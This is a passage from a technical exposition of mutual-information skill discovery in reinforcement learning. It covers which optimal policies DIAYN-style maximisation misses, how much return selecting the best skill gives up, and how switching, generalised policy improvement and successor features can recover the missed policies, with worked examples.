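The centre is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the midpoint between a₁ and a₂, and a₃ gets zero probability. This can be checked by giving a₃ a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.45 each, which lowers the mutual information from 0.253 to 0.237. Action a₃ leads to state 1 twice as often as a₁ or a₂ does.

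### Computing the optimum

For a given list of policies, a short procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best probabilities. It starts with a positive probability for each policy and repeats one update:

new p(z) ∝ p(z) exp(KL(ρ_z‖m))

Each round shifts probability from policies closer to the average to those further from it, which changes the average. In the three-room example, if all three actions start with probability one third, C's probability falls to 0.275 after one round. As it approaches zero, each round multiplies it by about 0.86. With a perfect discriminator, this is the same rule that DIAYN derives for the best learned prior.

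Listing the vertices is harder. On a 5-by-5 grid, Ji and colleagues drew 500 random rewards for each starting square and computed each reward's optimal occupancy, which is almost always at a vertex. They then ran Blahut–Arimoto on the vertices they had found. The resulting skills covered the whole grid when started from the central square. Random rewards usually miss some vertices, so this method gives a lower bound on the capacity.

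Eysenbach and colleagues tested their geometric results on environments with three states and randomly drawn dynamics, where the polytope lies in a flat triangle and is easy to draw. They plotted its vertices, the average occupancy of the optimal skills, and a curve of points at equal divergence from that average. In every plot, the skills are vertices on the curve and the remaining vertices lie inside it. Some environments had three skills, and at least one had only two, although its polytope had other vertices. Adding a third skill there would have reduced the average divergence, as adding C does in the three-room example. The plots show computed optima, so they confirm the geometry but do not show that a trained agent reaches those optima.

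### How many distinct skills?

Eysenbach and colleagues also use an equation-counting argument to limit the number of distinct skills to |S|. The average m has |S| entries that sum to 1, so |S| − 1 of them are free, and the radius R brings the number of unknowns to |S|. Each distinct skill adds an equation, KL(ρ_z‖m) = R. With |S| skills there are as many equations as unknowns, so a further skill could satisfy its equation only by coincidence.

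To rule out the coincidence, they assume that the vertices are not "concyclic", meaning that no more than |S| of them are at the same KL divergence from a common centre. In ordinary geometry, a circle passes through any three points that are not in a line, but it usually doesn't pass through a fourth. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption there could be more than |S| skills.

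Yang and colleagues don't make the assumption. They draw a three-state example with five vertices on the surface of the ball, where different sets of three score equally well on the objective. One set is spread out, while another contains two nearly identical skills. This tie is part of their case for different objectives, some based on the Wasserstein distance.

Their objection matters in practice because symmetry easily produces such ties. Suppose that six actions lead to three rooms with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one action for each possible order. By symmetry, all six are 0.201 nats from the even split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is the centre of the smallest ball. Choosing all six equally often is optimal, and this gives six distinct skills in an environment with four states (the start and the three rooms). But three of the actions are also enough:

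(0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6)

They average to the same even split, so they also reach 0.201 nats. An agent that learned only these three would maximise the objective but miss half of the vertices, all of which lie on the surface.

A weaker version of the bound holds without any condition on the vertices. The centre m is a weighted average of the vertices that the skills occupy. By Carathéodory's theorem, if the polytope has dimension d, m is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of these vertices. If we keep only those vertices, with their new weights, the average is still m and every remaining skill is still at divergence R from it, so the mutual information is still R. Some optimal solution therefore uses at most d + 1 skills. Since occupancies sum to 1, d is at most |S| − 1, which again gives at most |S| skills.

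The bound can be smaller than |S|. In the environment with six actions, every policy spends the same share of time at the start, so the polytope is two-dimensional and three skills are enough. The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal solution stays within the bound, though others may use more skills.

With four actions and ten states, ten skills are enough to maximise mutual information, while the upper bound of |A|^|S| allows over a million vertices. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude from this difference that maximising mutual information does not in general recover all optimal policies. They note that it can miss exponentially many optimal policies for every one it finds.

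The conclusion doesn't depend on the counting argument or its assumption, because one missed vertex is enough to prove it, and maximisation misses C in the three-room example. But the conclusion doesn't hold for every environment. In the two-room world with two doors, the polytope has two vertices and maximisation finds both.

### What happens to the extra codes

A fixed prior often has more codes than the optimum needs, and the spare codes often duplicate existing skills instead of adding the missed vertices. Suppose an agent in the three-room example has three equally likely codes. If it takes action A for two of them and B for the third, the mutual information is 0.279 nats. If it takes A, B and C, the mutual information is only 0.237 nats, because C is so close to the average that it adds less than a second copy of A. With four codes, or any larger even number, the agent can use A for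 half of them and B for the other half, which gives the full 0.310 nats.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, four vertices lie on the surface of the ball and there are four equally likely codes. Giving each vertex one code would put the average in the wrong place, so the optimum has two codes at one vertex and two at another, leaving the other two vertices without a code.

The researchers who developed these methods often argued that larger or continuous codes would let agents learn more skills, perhaps infinitely many. In the exact model, more codes can instead help by letting an agent use skills with unequal probabilities. Ji and colleagues consider two skills, one that never reaches a certain state and one that reaches it half of the time. The best probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5, which give 0.223 nats of mutual information, compared with 0.216 for equal probabilities. An agent with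 five equally likely codes can reach 0.223 by assigning three to the first skill and two to the second. With a continuous code, it can divide the range in any ratio, and Ji and colleagues prove that a uniform prior over such a code never lowers the maximum. A continuous code can therefore represent the best distribution over skills exactly, but it does not move any vertex to the surface of the ball.

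Too few codes can have the opposite effect, bringing in a vertex that the full optimum excludes. Suppose three actions each lead to their own room with probability 0.8 and to each of the other two with probability 0.1. A fourth action never leads to room 1, and leads to rooms 2 and 3 equally often. The smallest ball is centred on the even split and has radius 0.460, while the fourth action is only 0.405 from the centre. An agent with three equally likely codes assigns them to the first three actions and leaves out the fourth. With two codes, its best pair is the first and fourth actions, which give 0.423 nats, whereas any two of the first three give only 0.310. So the ball criterion is exact only if the agent has enough codes, in the right proportions, to reach the centre.

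### Two simple changes that also miss vertices

If the observer could see the agent's actions as well as its states, it could tell more policies apart. The objective would then be I((S, A);Z), and by the counting argument there could be up to |S| × |A| distinct skills. In the three-room example, this change recovers C. With three equally likely codes, each skill can take a different action at the start and repeat it in its room, where actions have no effect. Any single state-action pair then reveals the code, so the mutual information reaches its maximum, log 3. If two skills took the same first action, the observer could not tell them apart at the start, so every optimal set must include C.

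This does not work in general, because the extra skills may differ only in ways that the states do not show. Eysenbach and colleagues tabulate the state-action occupancies of seven policies in an example with three states and four actions. When we sum the occupancies over actions, six of the seven policies are vertices and the seventh lies inside. Maximising I(S;Z) covers three of the six, and so does maximising I((S, A);Z). The seven policies are a small sample, since three states and four actions allow 64 deterministic policies. The example shows that more visible detail need not lead to more vertices, but it does not show how often this happens.

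Another simple idea is to drop mutual information and train one skill for each state-action pair, with a reward of 1 for that pair and 0 for others. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this fails too, using a counterexample with three states, two actions in each, a uniformly random start and γ = 0.5. In this environment, no policy that is optimal for a single-pair reward is optimal for a reward of 1 in both state 1 and state 2.

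A simple set of dynamics reproduces the effect. In states 1 and 2 the agent can stay or go to state 3, and from state 3 it can go to either of the others. When the reward covers both states 1 and 2, the best policy stays in whichever of the two it is in, and its normalised return is 0.833. No single-pair reward leads to this policy. For example, if only staying in state 1 earns a reward, an agent in state 2 should go to state 1 through state 3. That policy earns 0.75 on the combined reward, and no other single-pair policy does better. There are only eight deterministic policies, and the method trains six skills, but it still misses the policies that are best for this simple task.

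### What the model assumes

These results describe the exact maximum of I(S;Z). DIAYN is trained to maximise a lower bound that depends on an imperfect discriminator, and gradient updates may stop before reaching that bound's maximum. DIAYN also adds a bonus for random actions, which the geometric analysis leaves out. A skill that acts randomly is usually not at a vertex, so with this bonus even a perfectly trained agent may have skills in the interior of the polytope.

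The model also gives each policy its own parameters, so changing one skill never affects another. In a real agent, all the skills share a network, which may be unable to represent some occupancies. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether such agents learn fewer distinct skills than the model predicts, and how the restriction shifts the average.

Finally, the bound of |S| skills is only informative when the number of states is finite and fairly small. A robot's joint angles and velocities vary continuously, so |S| is infinite. The smallest ball can still exist in this case, because the theorem of Ji and colleagues covers continuous states as long as the capacity is finite. But they also show that the capacity can be infinite. If an agent can go from the start to any one of K final states and remain there, the capacity is γ log K, which grows without limit as K does. With a continuum of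 final states there is no smallest ball, and the criterion no longer identifies which policies the agent will miss.

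## Which tasks are lost when the agent picks its best skill?

The simplest way to use a set of skills on a new task is selection, which means running the one with the highest return. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, call the result a set-max policy. They show that a way of combining policies does at least as well as selection if it never does worse than any of the policies it combines, on any task. Drawing a skill at random doesn't meet this condition, because mixing the best skill with a worse one lowers the return.

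Picking the best skill solves a task if at least one skill is optimal for its reward. Otherwise the task is lost, and every optimal policy is at a missed vertex or is a mixture of missed vertices. A task is still solved if a learned skill ties with an optimal missed vertex. In the three-room example, exact maximisation of mutual information learns A and B and misses C. With rewards of 1, 0 and 2.25 in the three rooms, A and C are both optimal, so an agent with only A and B can do as well as possible by picking A. If the reward in room 3 rises to 2.26, A is no longer optimal and the task is lost.

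### A cone of rewards for each vertex

The rewards for which a vertex v is optimal form the set

N(v) = {r : v · r ≥ w · r for every achievable occupancy w}

This set is a cone, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. It is also convex, because a policy that is optimal for two rewards is optimal for their sum. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cone to infer a reward from observed behaviour.

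In the three-room example, C is optimal when it does at least as well as both A and B. Writing r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rewards in the rooms, the two conditions combine into one:

r₃ − (r₁ + r₂)/2 ≥ 1.75 |r₁ − r₂|

Room 3 must therefore beat the average of rooms 1 and 2 by at least 1.75 times the difference between those two. If rooms 1 and 2 are equally good, any advantage for room 3 is enough. If one is much better than the other, the agent should aim for that one instead.

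Finding an optimal policy is a linear program, since it means maximising a linear function over a polytope. Each vertex of the polytope has a cone, the set of objectives for which that vertex is optimal. *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues, 2025) proves that these cones fill the whole space of objectives and overlap only at their borders. The lost tasks are therefore exactly the rewards in the cones of the missed vertices, apart from rewards on the borders.

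Some differences between rewards don't affect the choice of policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removes these differences by projecting the reward onto the space that the polytope spans. In the three-room example, a reward consists of four numbers, but every policy gets the same reward at the start, and adding a constant to all the rooms changes every policy's return by the same amount. That leaves two dimensions, so we can draw each reward as an arrow in the plane of the triangle ABC.

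In this plane, the borders of a corner's cone are perpendicular to the two sides that meet at that corner. A corner with an angle of θ degrees has a cone of 180 − θ degrees, so sharper corners have wider cones. In the triangle, C has an angle of 127.3 degrees and a cone of 52.7 degrees. A and B each have an angle of 26.3 degrees and a cone of 153.7 degrees. The three cones add up to 360 degrees.

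### What share of tasks is lost?

The cones depend only on the environment, but the share of tasks in each cone also depends on which rewards are likely. Turner and colleagues define the probability that a behaviour is optimal under a given distribution over rewards, and note that a distribution concentrated on a single reward can make this probability 0 or 1.

A common neutral choice is an isotropic distribution, under which all reward directions are equally likely. Independent normal rewards with mean zero and the same variance in every state have this property. The probability that a vertex is optimal is then the fraction of directions in its cone, as Friedlander and colleagues show for linear programs in general. C's cone covers 52.7 of 360 degrees, or 14.6%, so an agent that has learned only A and B loses about one task in seven.

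Other distributions give different shares for the same cone:

| Rewards in the three rooms | Share of tasks lost without C |
|---|---|
| Independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability | 12.5% |
| Independent, normal, equal variances | 14.6% |
| Independent, uniform between 0 and 1 | 14.8% |
| Independent, normal, standard deviation three times as large in room 3 | 28.5% |
| 1 in one room chosen at random, 0 in the others | 33.3% |
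| Normal in room 3, always 0 in the others | 50% |

The share also depends on how far C is from the other two actions. Maximisation starts to learn C when its probability of reaching room 3 is 0.40. If the probability were just under that, C's share under isotropic rewards would be about 20%.

Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that selecting the best skill is suboptimal for a large number of rewards, because many vertices can be missed. But the number of missed vertices doesn't determine the share of tasks lost, since each missed vertex might be optimal for only a narrow cone of rewards. In the previous section's example with six actions, each action is optimal for one sixth of isotropic rewards, by symmetry. Learning three of the actions is enough to maximise mutual information, and an agent that learns only three loses half of all tasks.

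The share of tasks lost can also be close to 100%. Suppose an agent starts in one of ten corridors at random. Each corridor has its own left and right rooms, and the agent stays in the room it enters. A deterministic policy chooses a direction for each corridor, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vertices, all with cones of the same size. If one skill always goes left, another always goes right, and both are equally likely, the final room identifies the skill, so the mutual information is log 2 if we leave out the first step. No set of skills can have higher mutual information, because every vertex is log 2 from the average of these two. But these two skills are optimal for only 2 of every 1,024 tasks, or about 0.2%. Even 30 different skills, one for each state, would cover only 3%.

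### How much return does selection give up?

On a lost task, the best skill may still come close to the optimum. With a reward of 1 in room 3 alone, selection from A and B gets a third of the best return, but this ratio changes if we add a constant to the reward. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 in every state raises the return of A and B from 0.09 to 1.09 and that of C from 0.27 to 1.27, so selection gets 86% of the optimum. The regret, or shortfall from the optimum, is 0.18 in both cases.

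The distance from a missed vertex v to the nearest mixture of skills, q, also limits the regret. Picking the best skill does at least as well as q on every reward r, so the regret in v's cone is at most (v − q) · r. For reward arrows of length 1, this is at most the distance from v to q, and the reward that points from q to v reaches that limit. For C, the distance is 0.245γ.

The average loss over many tasks is smaller than the worst-case loss. If the rewards in the rooms are independent and normal with variance 1, any action chosen in advance returns zero on average. Choosing the better of A and B after seeing the reward returns 0.395γ on average, and choosing the best of all three actions returns 0.418γ. The agent without C therefore loses 14.6% of tasks but only 5.5% of the average return. In the symmetric example, an agent with three of the six actions loses half of the tasks and 13%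 of the average return.

In the ten corridors, however, picking the better skill does poorly by either measure. The better of the two skills earns 0.178γ on average, while a policy that can choose separately in each corridor earns 0.564γ. With n corridors, selection earns only 1/√n of the achievable average, because a skill that is right in some corridors is usually wrong in others.

The agent cannot determine its regret from the skills' returns. When the reward is in room 3, the agent finds that A and B each earn 0.1γ. It would find the same returns in an environment where C was an exact copy of A, and there 0.1γ would be the best possible return. A tie between skills doesn't show that the agent is missing a better policy either, because skills also tie when all policies are equally good.

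Someone who knows the transition rule can check for a shortfall. Kim and colleagues write the search for the best occupancy as a linear program and use its dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. To use the dual, one assigns each state a number V(s) that satisfies, for every action a,

V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

For any such V, no policy has a normalised return above (1 − γ) Σ p₀(s) V(s). In the three-room example with γ = 0.9 and the reward in room 3, setting V to 10 in room 3, 0 in rooms 1 and 2, and 2.7 at the start gives an upper limit of 0.27, which is C's return. A and B each return 0.09, and the gap between this and the limit shows that a better policy exists. Finding the lowest limit takes as much work as solving the task, and many skill discovery methods, including DIAYN, do not learn the transition rule.

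### What mutual information guarantees

Does higher mutual information at least ensure a good return from selection? Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for environments with finitely many states. They draw the reward of each state independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution that gives every state a positive probability. With a uniform b, the variance in every state equals the number of states, |S|, and the rewards are isotropic. Let J be the average return of the best skill over these rewards. The theorem states that

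J ≥ I(S;Z) / (c√(2π)) ≈ 0.50 I(S;Z)

where c ≈ 0.80 is the largest value of log(1 + x)/√x. The average best-skill return is therefore at least about half the mutual information in nats. The result holds for any set of skills and any prior over them, whether or not they maximise mutual information. It assumes that the agent always identifies the best skill and then runs it unchanged.

The variance 1/b(s) makes the result independent of how finely we divide the states. If we split each state into two identical halves, a skill divides its time between them. With the variance fixed at 1, the differing rewards of the two halves would partly cancel out. But 1/b(s) doubles when a state is split, which exactly offsets the cancellation. For rewards with variance 1, the guarantee shrinks to about 0.50 I(S;Z)/√|S|.

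The proof measures how far each skill's occupancy ρ_z is from the average occupancy m:

d(z)² = Σ (ρ_z(s) − m(s))² / b(s)

It then has three steps:

1. The best skill earns at least as much as skill z, and at least as much as m. The larger of two numbers x and y is (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2. Both returns average zero over the rewards, so J is at least half the average size of the difference between them.
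2. This difference is normally distributed with standard deviation d(z), so its average size is d(z)√(2/π). Hence J ≥ d(z)/√(2π) for every skill. The same holds for D, the root mean square of d(z) over the skills.
3. The mutual information is at most cD. This follows from a standard inequality between the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared relative differences between two distributions.

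Dividing the third inequality by c√(2π) and combining it with the second gives the theorem.

The theorem guarantees a minimum return for selection but does not limit its regret. In the ten corridors, if we leave out the first step and give each of the 20 rooms a variance of 20, the guaranteed average return is 0.34. The better skill earns 0.80, and the optimal policies earn 2.52.

### When is the guarantee close to the true return?

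Ji and colleagues compared the two sides of the inequality in small environments where they could compute both. The first had a central starting state surrounded by four absorbing states, one for each direction of movement, and they varied how strongly each action favoured its own target. When the actions had little effect, the true average return was far above the guarantee, and the gap narrowed as their effect grew.

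This happens because, when the actions have only a small effect, halving that effect halves the return but cuts the mutual information to about a quarter. If each action reaches its target with probability 0.4 and each other state with probability 0.2, the mutual information over the four targets is only 0.054 nats. The guarantee is then 0.027, while the best skill earns 0.41, about 15 times as much. With perfect control, the guarantee is 0.69 and the best skill earns 2.06, about three times as much.

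In their other comparison, Ji and colleagues kept control perfect and varied the number of targets, K, with one skill for each. The guarantee fell further below the true return as K grew. It was 0.34 against a true return of 0.80 with two targets, and 2.3 against about 25 with 100. The proof compares one skill at a time with the average, so it doesn't account for the benefit of picking the best of many. They conclude that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinguishable regions.

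The bound is loose in the three-room example, even though control is fairly strong and there are only two skills. The mutual information of 0.310 nats guarantees an average return of 0.15, while the better of A and B earns 0.68 for rewards with variance 3.

### More information can mean a lower return

We cannot tell which of two sets of skills is better from a lower limit on the return. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, two skills each reach their own absorbing state with certainty. From the second, three skills each reach their own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. The first set has more mutual information, 0.693 nats against 0.394, but by their measure the second has a higher average best-skill return, 0.95 against 0.80.

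This reversal depends on how the rewards are scaled. With b uniform over the targets in each case, the reward variance is 2 for the first set and 3 for the second. If both starting states belonged to one environment with the same reward variance everywhere, the first set would earn slightly more, 0.564 against 0.550 for a variance of 1. A small change to the three skills restores the reversal. If they reach their own targets with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, they earn 0.592 with a variance of 1, and their mutual information is 0.460 nats, still well below 0.693.

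In the three-room example, a set of skills with lower mutual information can give a higher average return, even in the same environment and from the same starting state. Adding C to A and B, with all skills equally likely, lowers the mutual information from 0.310 to 0.237 nats but raises the average return from picking the best skill. How close C is to a mixture of A and B doesn't matter to an agent that picks a skill by its return.

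For isotropic rewards, the average best return depends on the Gaussian width of the skills' occupancies, a measure of how widely they are spread in Euclidean space. The skills that maximisation learns depend instead on the smallest ball in KL divergence. This difference also matters when an agent can choose where to wait for its task. On a 5-by-5 grid, Ji and colleagues trained an agent to seek states from which its skills could have high mutual information, and it moved to the central square, from which it can quickly reach a reward on any side. The theorem guarantees a higher minimum return from such states, but a state with lower mutual information may offer a better average return.

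### Distinguishable skills with nearly equal returns

The theorem also relies on rewards being independent across states. In a continuous space, neighbouring positions often have similar rewards. Ji and colleagues show that skills can then be easy to tell apart but have the same return.

Their construction takes the environment with K final states from the previous section, where the mutual information can reach γ log K, and places all of these states inside a ball of radius ε. Each skill goes directly to its own state. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the skills' returns differ by at most 2γε. With γ = 0.9, a thousand skills, a radius of one centimetre and distance measured in metres, the mutual information is 6.2 nats, but the returns differ by at most 0.018.

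In this construction the agent loses almost nothing, because every state it could choose lies inside the ball and no policy does much better than any other. The loss is larger if the environment also has more distant states. For example, an agent might be able to jump from one end of a ten-metre corridor to any point in it and stay there. Ten skills that stop one centimetre apart, all in the first ten centimetres, have the same mutual information as ten skills that stop one metre apart, so maximising mutual information with ten codes does not favour either set. But if the reward is the distance from the start in metres, the best skill in the first set has a normalised return of 0.1γ, and the best in the second has 10γ. Eysenbach and colleagues added DIAYN's bonus for random actions partly to counter this problem.

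### Rewards that the skills do not affect

In real tasks, states seldom matter equally. Someone training a delivery robot may care a great deal about where a parcel ends up and hardly at all about the robot's posture. Ji and colleagues extend their theorem to uneven reward distributions by multiplying the guarantee by √λ, where λ is the smallest variance of the rescaled reward in any direction. If the reward never varies in even one direction, λ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

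They also construct an extreme case in which the skills have a mutual information of γ log K, but selecting among them brings no benefit because the reward varies only in directions that differences between skills cannot affect. This proves that high mutual information does not guarantee a benefit from selection. No task is lost in this example, however, since the skills cover every reachable target and all policies perform equally well.

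In the three-room example, suppose the reward in room 3 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other rewards are always 0. Pretraining has produced skills A and B, which differ only in how they divide their time between rooms 1 and 2. Both reach room 3 with probability 0.1, so choosing between them gains nothing on any task, even though their mutual information is 0.310 nats. An agent that also had C could use it whenever the reward in room 3 was positive, and would earn 0.08γ on average. Without C, the agent loses those tasks, which are half of the total.

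A user who writes a reward after pretraining is usually in this uneven setting. High mutual information means that the skills differ, but they may not differ in anything the user wants to control.

The user can test for this before relying on selection. If the training program has recorded how much time each skill spends in each state, the user can compute every skill's return on any reward defined on states as a dot product, without running the agent again. The user can then easily write down a sample of plausible rewards and compare the skills on each. If the returns barely differ on any of them, the skills do not differ in ways the user cares about. If the returns do differ, selecting among the skills helps, but a missed policy may still do much better. The user can also bring information about likely tasks into pretraining. *COLLIE* describes methods that do this by using people's choices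 between pairs of behaviours to guide skill discovery.

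## Can combining skills recover the missed policies?

An agent whose best skill does badly on a task can still combine its skills. Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) warn that this may not be enough, because MISL skills do not include every optimal policy. But a missed policy may consist entirely of actions that one skill or another takes, and some ways of combining skills can produce actions that no skill takes.

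### Mixing and switching

Drawing a skill at random for each episode doesn't recover the missed policies, because the return is an average of the skills' returns and no mixture of skills reaches a missed vertex.

Switching skills at every state can recover more policies. A controller picks a skill based on the current state, runs it for one step, and then picks again. If the skills are deterministic, the agent can follow any policy that chooses, in each state, an action that some skill takes there. In effect, the task is the original one with fewer actions available in each state, and the agent can behave optimally if an optimal action is still available in every state it reaches.

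Suppose an agent walks through a left or right passage to a junction, then turns left or right into a room, where it stays. With γ = 0.9, it spends 0.1 of its discounted time at the start, 0.09 in the passage, 0.081 at the junction and 0.729 in the room. The four vertices are LL, LR, RL and RR. An agent can maximise mutual information with LL and RR alone, because all four vertices are equally far from the average of these two. A controller that follows LL at the start and switches to RR at the junction produces LR, one of the two missed vertices. If the reward is 8.1 in the left passage and 1 in the right-hand room, LL and RR each have a normalised return of 0.729, while LR has 1.458.

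Combining skills helps most in the ten corridors of the previous section, where an agent that picks one skill loses almost every task. A controller that chooses between "always left" and "always right" separately in each corridor can produce all the vertices, so the agent loses no tasks.

In the three-room example, however, switching between skills doesn't help, because the agent makes only one decision and none of its skills takes C. A skill that acts partly at random, as DIAYN's bonus encourages, may sometimes take C, but the controller can then take C only as often as that skill does. With a reward in room 3, a skill that takes C 5% of the time and A otherwise earns 0.11γ, while always taking C earns 0.3γ.

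Switching can also depend on what a skill would do in places it never reaches on its own. In the example with two passages, both skills pass through the same junction. If each passage led to its own junction, RR would never reach the left one. The controller could then produce LR only if RR happened to turn right there, and the mutual information doesn't depend on that choice because it doesn't affect RR's occupancy.

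### Holding a skill for several steps

Learning which skill to use in every state may be as hard as learning the task from scratch, so many controllers choose skills less often, as in the DIAYN experiments. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes the usual formal model, in which the controller selects an option and cannot select another until the first option's stopping rule ends it. The controller's problem is then a semi-Markov decision process, in which one choice can last several time steps.

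Holding a skill for several steps never adds occupancies beyond those a controller can produce by switching at every state. At every step the agent takes an action that some skill takes in the current state. A Markov policy can match the resulting occupancy by mixing those actions, and a controller that switches at every state can produce this policy. But holding can rule out some occupancies. In the example with two passages, the agent makes its choices at steps 0 and 2. A controller that holds each skill for two steps can still produce LR. A controller that holds each skill for three steps can produce only LL and RR, because the agent is already in its final room when the controller chooses again.

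A short sequence of skills can be enough if each skill is held for a time that suits the task. In a four-room grid example from *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026), the single behaviour that the method chose for a task never reached the goal, but three behaviours in a row, each held for six steps, came close to the optimal path.

### Generalised policy improvement

The agent can also keep control itself and consult the skills' value estimates at every step. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, distinguishes this from following one active option. The best-known version is generalised policy improvement (GPI), which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Let Q_z(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following skill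 z from then on. The GPI policy is

π(s) = argmax over a of [max over z of Q_z(s, a)]

The agent compares all the basic actions, including those that no skill would take in this state. If the values are exact, then for every state and action

Q_π(s, a) ≥ max over z of Q_z(s, a)

The GPI policy is at least as good as every skill from every state. Suppose the agent takes action a, then one GPI action, and then follows the skill under which that GPI action has the highest value. GPI picks the action with the highest value under any skill, so this plan is worth at least as much as following any single skill after a. By the same argument, replacing the next action with a GPI action cannot lower the value. If we keep replacing actions this way, the agent follows GPI throughout.

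In the three-room example with a reward in room 3 and γ = 0.9, the normalised values at the start are 0.09 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.27 for C. These values are the same under both skills because actions have no effect once the agent is in a room. GPI therefore takes C, the missed vertex. GPI is also optimal for every other reward, since the value of each first action equals the return the agent will get after taking it. The agent could even recover B and C from skill A alone, provided that it knew where B and C lead.

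That knowledge may be hard to get. After training, skills A and B never take C, so any data about C must come from exploration, perhaps early in pretraining. A neural network will still estimate C's value, but perhaps poorly. If the estimate is too low, the agent ignores C when it should take it. If it is too high, the agent can do worse than its best skill. For example, if the reward of 1 is in room 1 instead, C earns 0.315 and A earns 0.72.

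Barreto and colleagues' 2016 theorem allows for such errors. If every value estimate is within ε of the truth, the GPI policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best skill, or 20ε when γ = 0.9. They also point out that an overestimate may determine the agent's action. In their experiments, the agent kept updating whichever estimate had determined its latest action, so that it would not repeat a mistake indefinitely.

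### Where GPI falls short

GPI considers one free action followed by a single skill. It can miss a good plan that needs two new actions in a row.

Suppose the agent can start by entering a side room with a reward of 0.1 or a hallway with no reward. From the hallway it can enter a far room with a reward of 1 or an empty room, and it stays in whichever room it reaches. Its only skill enters the side room from the start and the empty room from the hallway. With γ = 0.9, entering the side room has a normalised value of 0.09. Entering the hallway and then following the skill has a value of 0, because the skill leads to the empty room. GPI therefore enters the side room and earns 0.09, although the best policy earns 0.81.

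If the agent were already in the hallway, GPI would take it on to the far room. To use this fact, the agent would need a second round of improvement, in which it works out the values of its GPI policy, under which entering the hallway is worth 0.81, and then chooses the best actions again. This is ordinary policy improvement, and it requires new learning or computation for each task.

The skill in this example never enters the hallway, whereas the skills that exactly maximise mutual information must together visit every reachable state. GPI can fail with these skills too. Suppose that room 3 in the three-room example has a lobby, where an agent on its way in must choose between A, B and C again, with the same probabilities. This time it stays in whichever room it reaches. Exact maximisation learns "always A" and "always B", both at a divergence of 0.304 nats from their average, and every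 other vertex is closer. Now let the reward be 1 in room 3 and 0.1 in room 1, with γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Normalised return |
|---|---|
| Always A (the best skill) | 0.087 |
| A at the start, C in the lobby (GPI) | 0.099 |
| Always C (optimal) | 0.113 |

At the start, GPI gives C a value of only 0.075, because it calculates that value as if the agent will take A in the lobby. The agent therefore takes A first, and takes C only if chance sends it to the lobby.

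Switching can succeed where GPI fails if the best plan changes skills several times. Suppose two hallways in a row lead to the far room. Skill 1 enters the side room at the start, but would continue through the first hallway and turn aside in the second. Skill 2 enters the first hallway and turns aside there, but would continue through the second. A controller can reach the far room by using skill 2, then skill 1, then skill 2. GPI gives the first hallway a value of 0 because each skill, if followed to the end, turns aside before the far room.

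### Successor features

To use GPI on a new task, the agent needs the value of every action under every skill for the new reward. Learning all these values separately could take longer than learning the task. Successor features remove the need to do so when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

Let φ(s) be a list of d features of a state, such as which room it is in or how far it is from a target, and let the reward be r(s) = φ(s) · w for some weights w. The successor features of skill z are

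ψ_z(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …]

where the agent starts in s₀ = s, takes action a and then follows z. Since the reward is linear in the features,

Q_z(s, a) = ψ_z(s, a) · w

The agent can learn ψ before it knows the weights w by treating each feature as a reward and using any reinforcement learning method that estimates values. When a task arrives, the agent needs only w, which it can estimate by ordinary regression from examples of states and rewards.

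In the three-room example, we can use one feature per room, equal to 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the successor features of taking C at the start are 9 × (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) = (3.15, 3.15, 2.7). For a reward in room 3, the weights are (0, 0, 1), so the value is 2.7, or 0.27 after normalising.

With one feature for each state, averaging a skill's successor features over starting states and the skill's own first actions gives its state occupancy divided by 1 − γ. The occupancy is enough to calculate the skill's return, but to apply GPI, the agent needs a separate successor-feature vector for each state and action, including actions the skill never takes.

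Barreto and colleagues (in the 2016 paper) also limit how far GPI can fall below the optimum. Suppose that each skill is optimal for some known weights, and let δ be the distance from the new weights to the nearest of these. The loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) (φ_max δ + ε)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. An agent should therefore do well on tasks similar to ones it has solved. The limit can be very loose, though. In the three-room example, the reward in room 3 is 0.36 away from the nearest reward for which A is optimal, so the theorem allows a loss of 7.2 even with exact values. The best possible return is only 2.7, and GPI actually loses nothing.

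"Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning" tested successor features with GPI on 250 navigation tasks in four simulated rooms, where the agent collected some kinds of object and avoided others. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps. The agent's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agent had learned its policies on earlier rewards in the same sequence, so the experiment does not show how well GPI works with skills from reward-free pretraining.

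### Building a convex coverage set

An agent that knows the features can choose which policies to learn and aim for a convex coverage set, which here contains an optimal policy for every reward φ · w. Selecting the best policy in such a set for a given reward is therefore always optimal. GPI never does worse than selection, so GPI over the set is also optimal, as Alegre and colleagues proved in 2022.

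Their definition allows only weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. They justify this by noting that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its optimal policies, but such rescaling cannot make a negative weight positive. With one feature per state, the restriction doesn't matter, because we can make all the weights non-negative by adding a constant to the reward in every state. With other features, a user who wants to penalise a quantity must include a feature that falls as that quantity rises, such as minus the fuel used.

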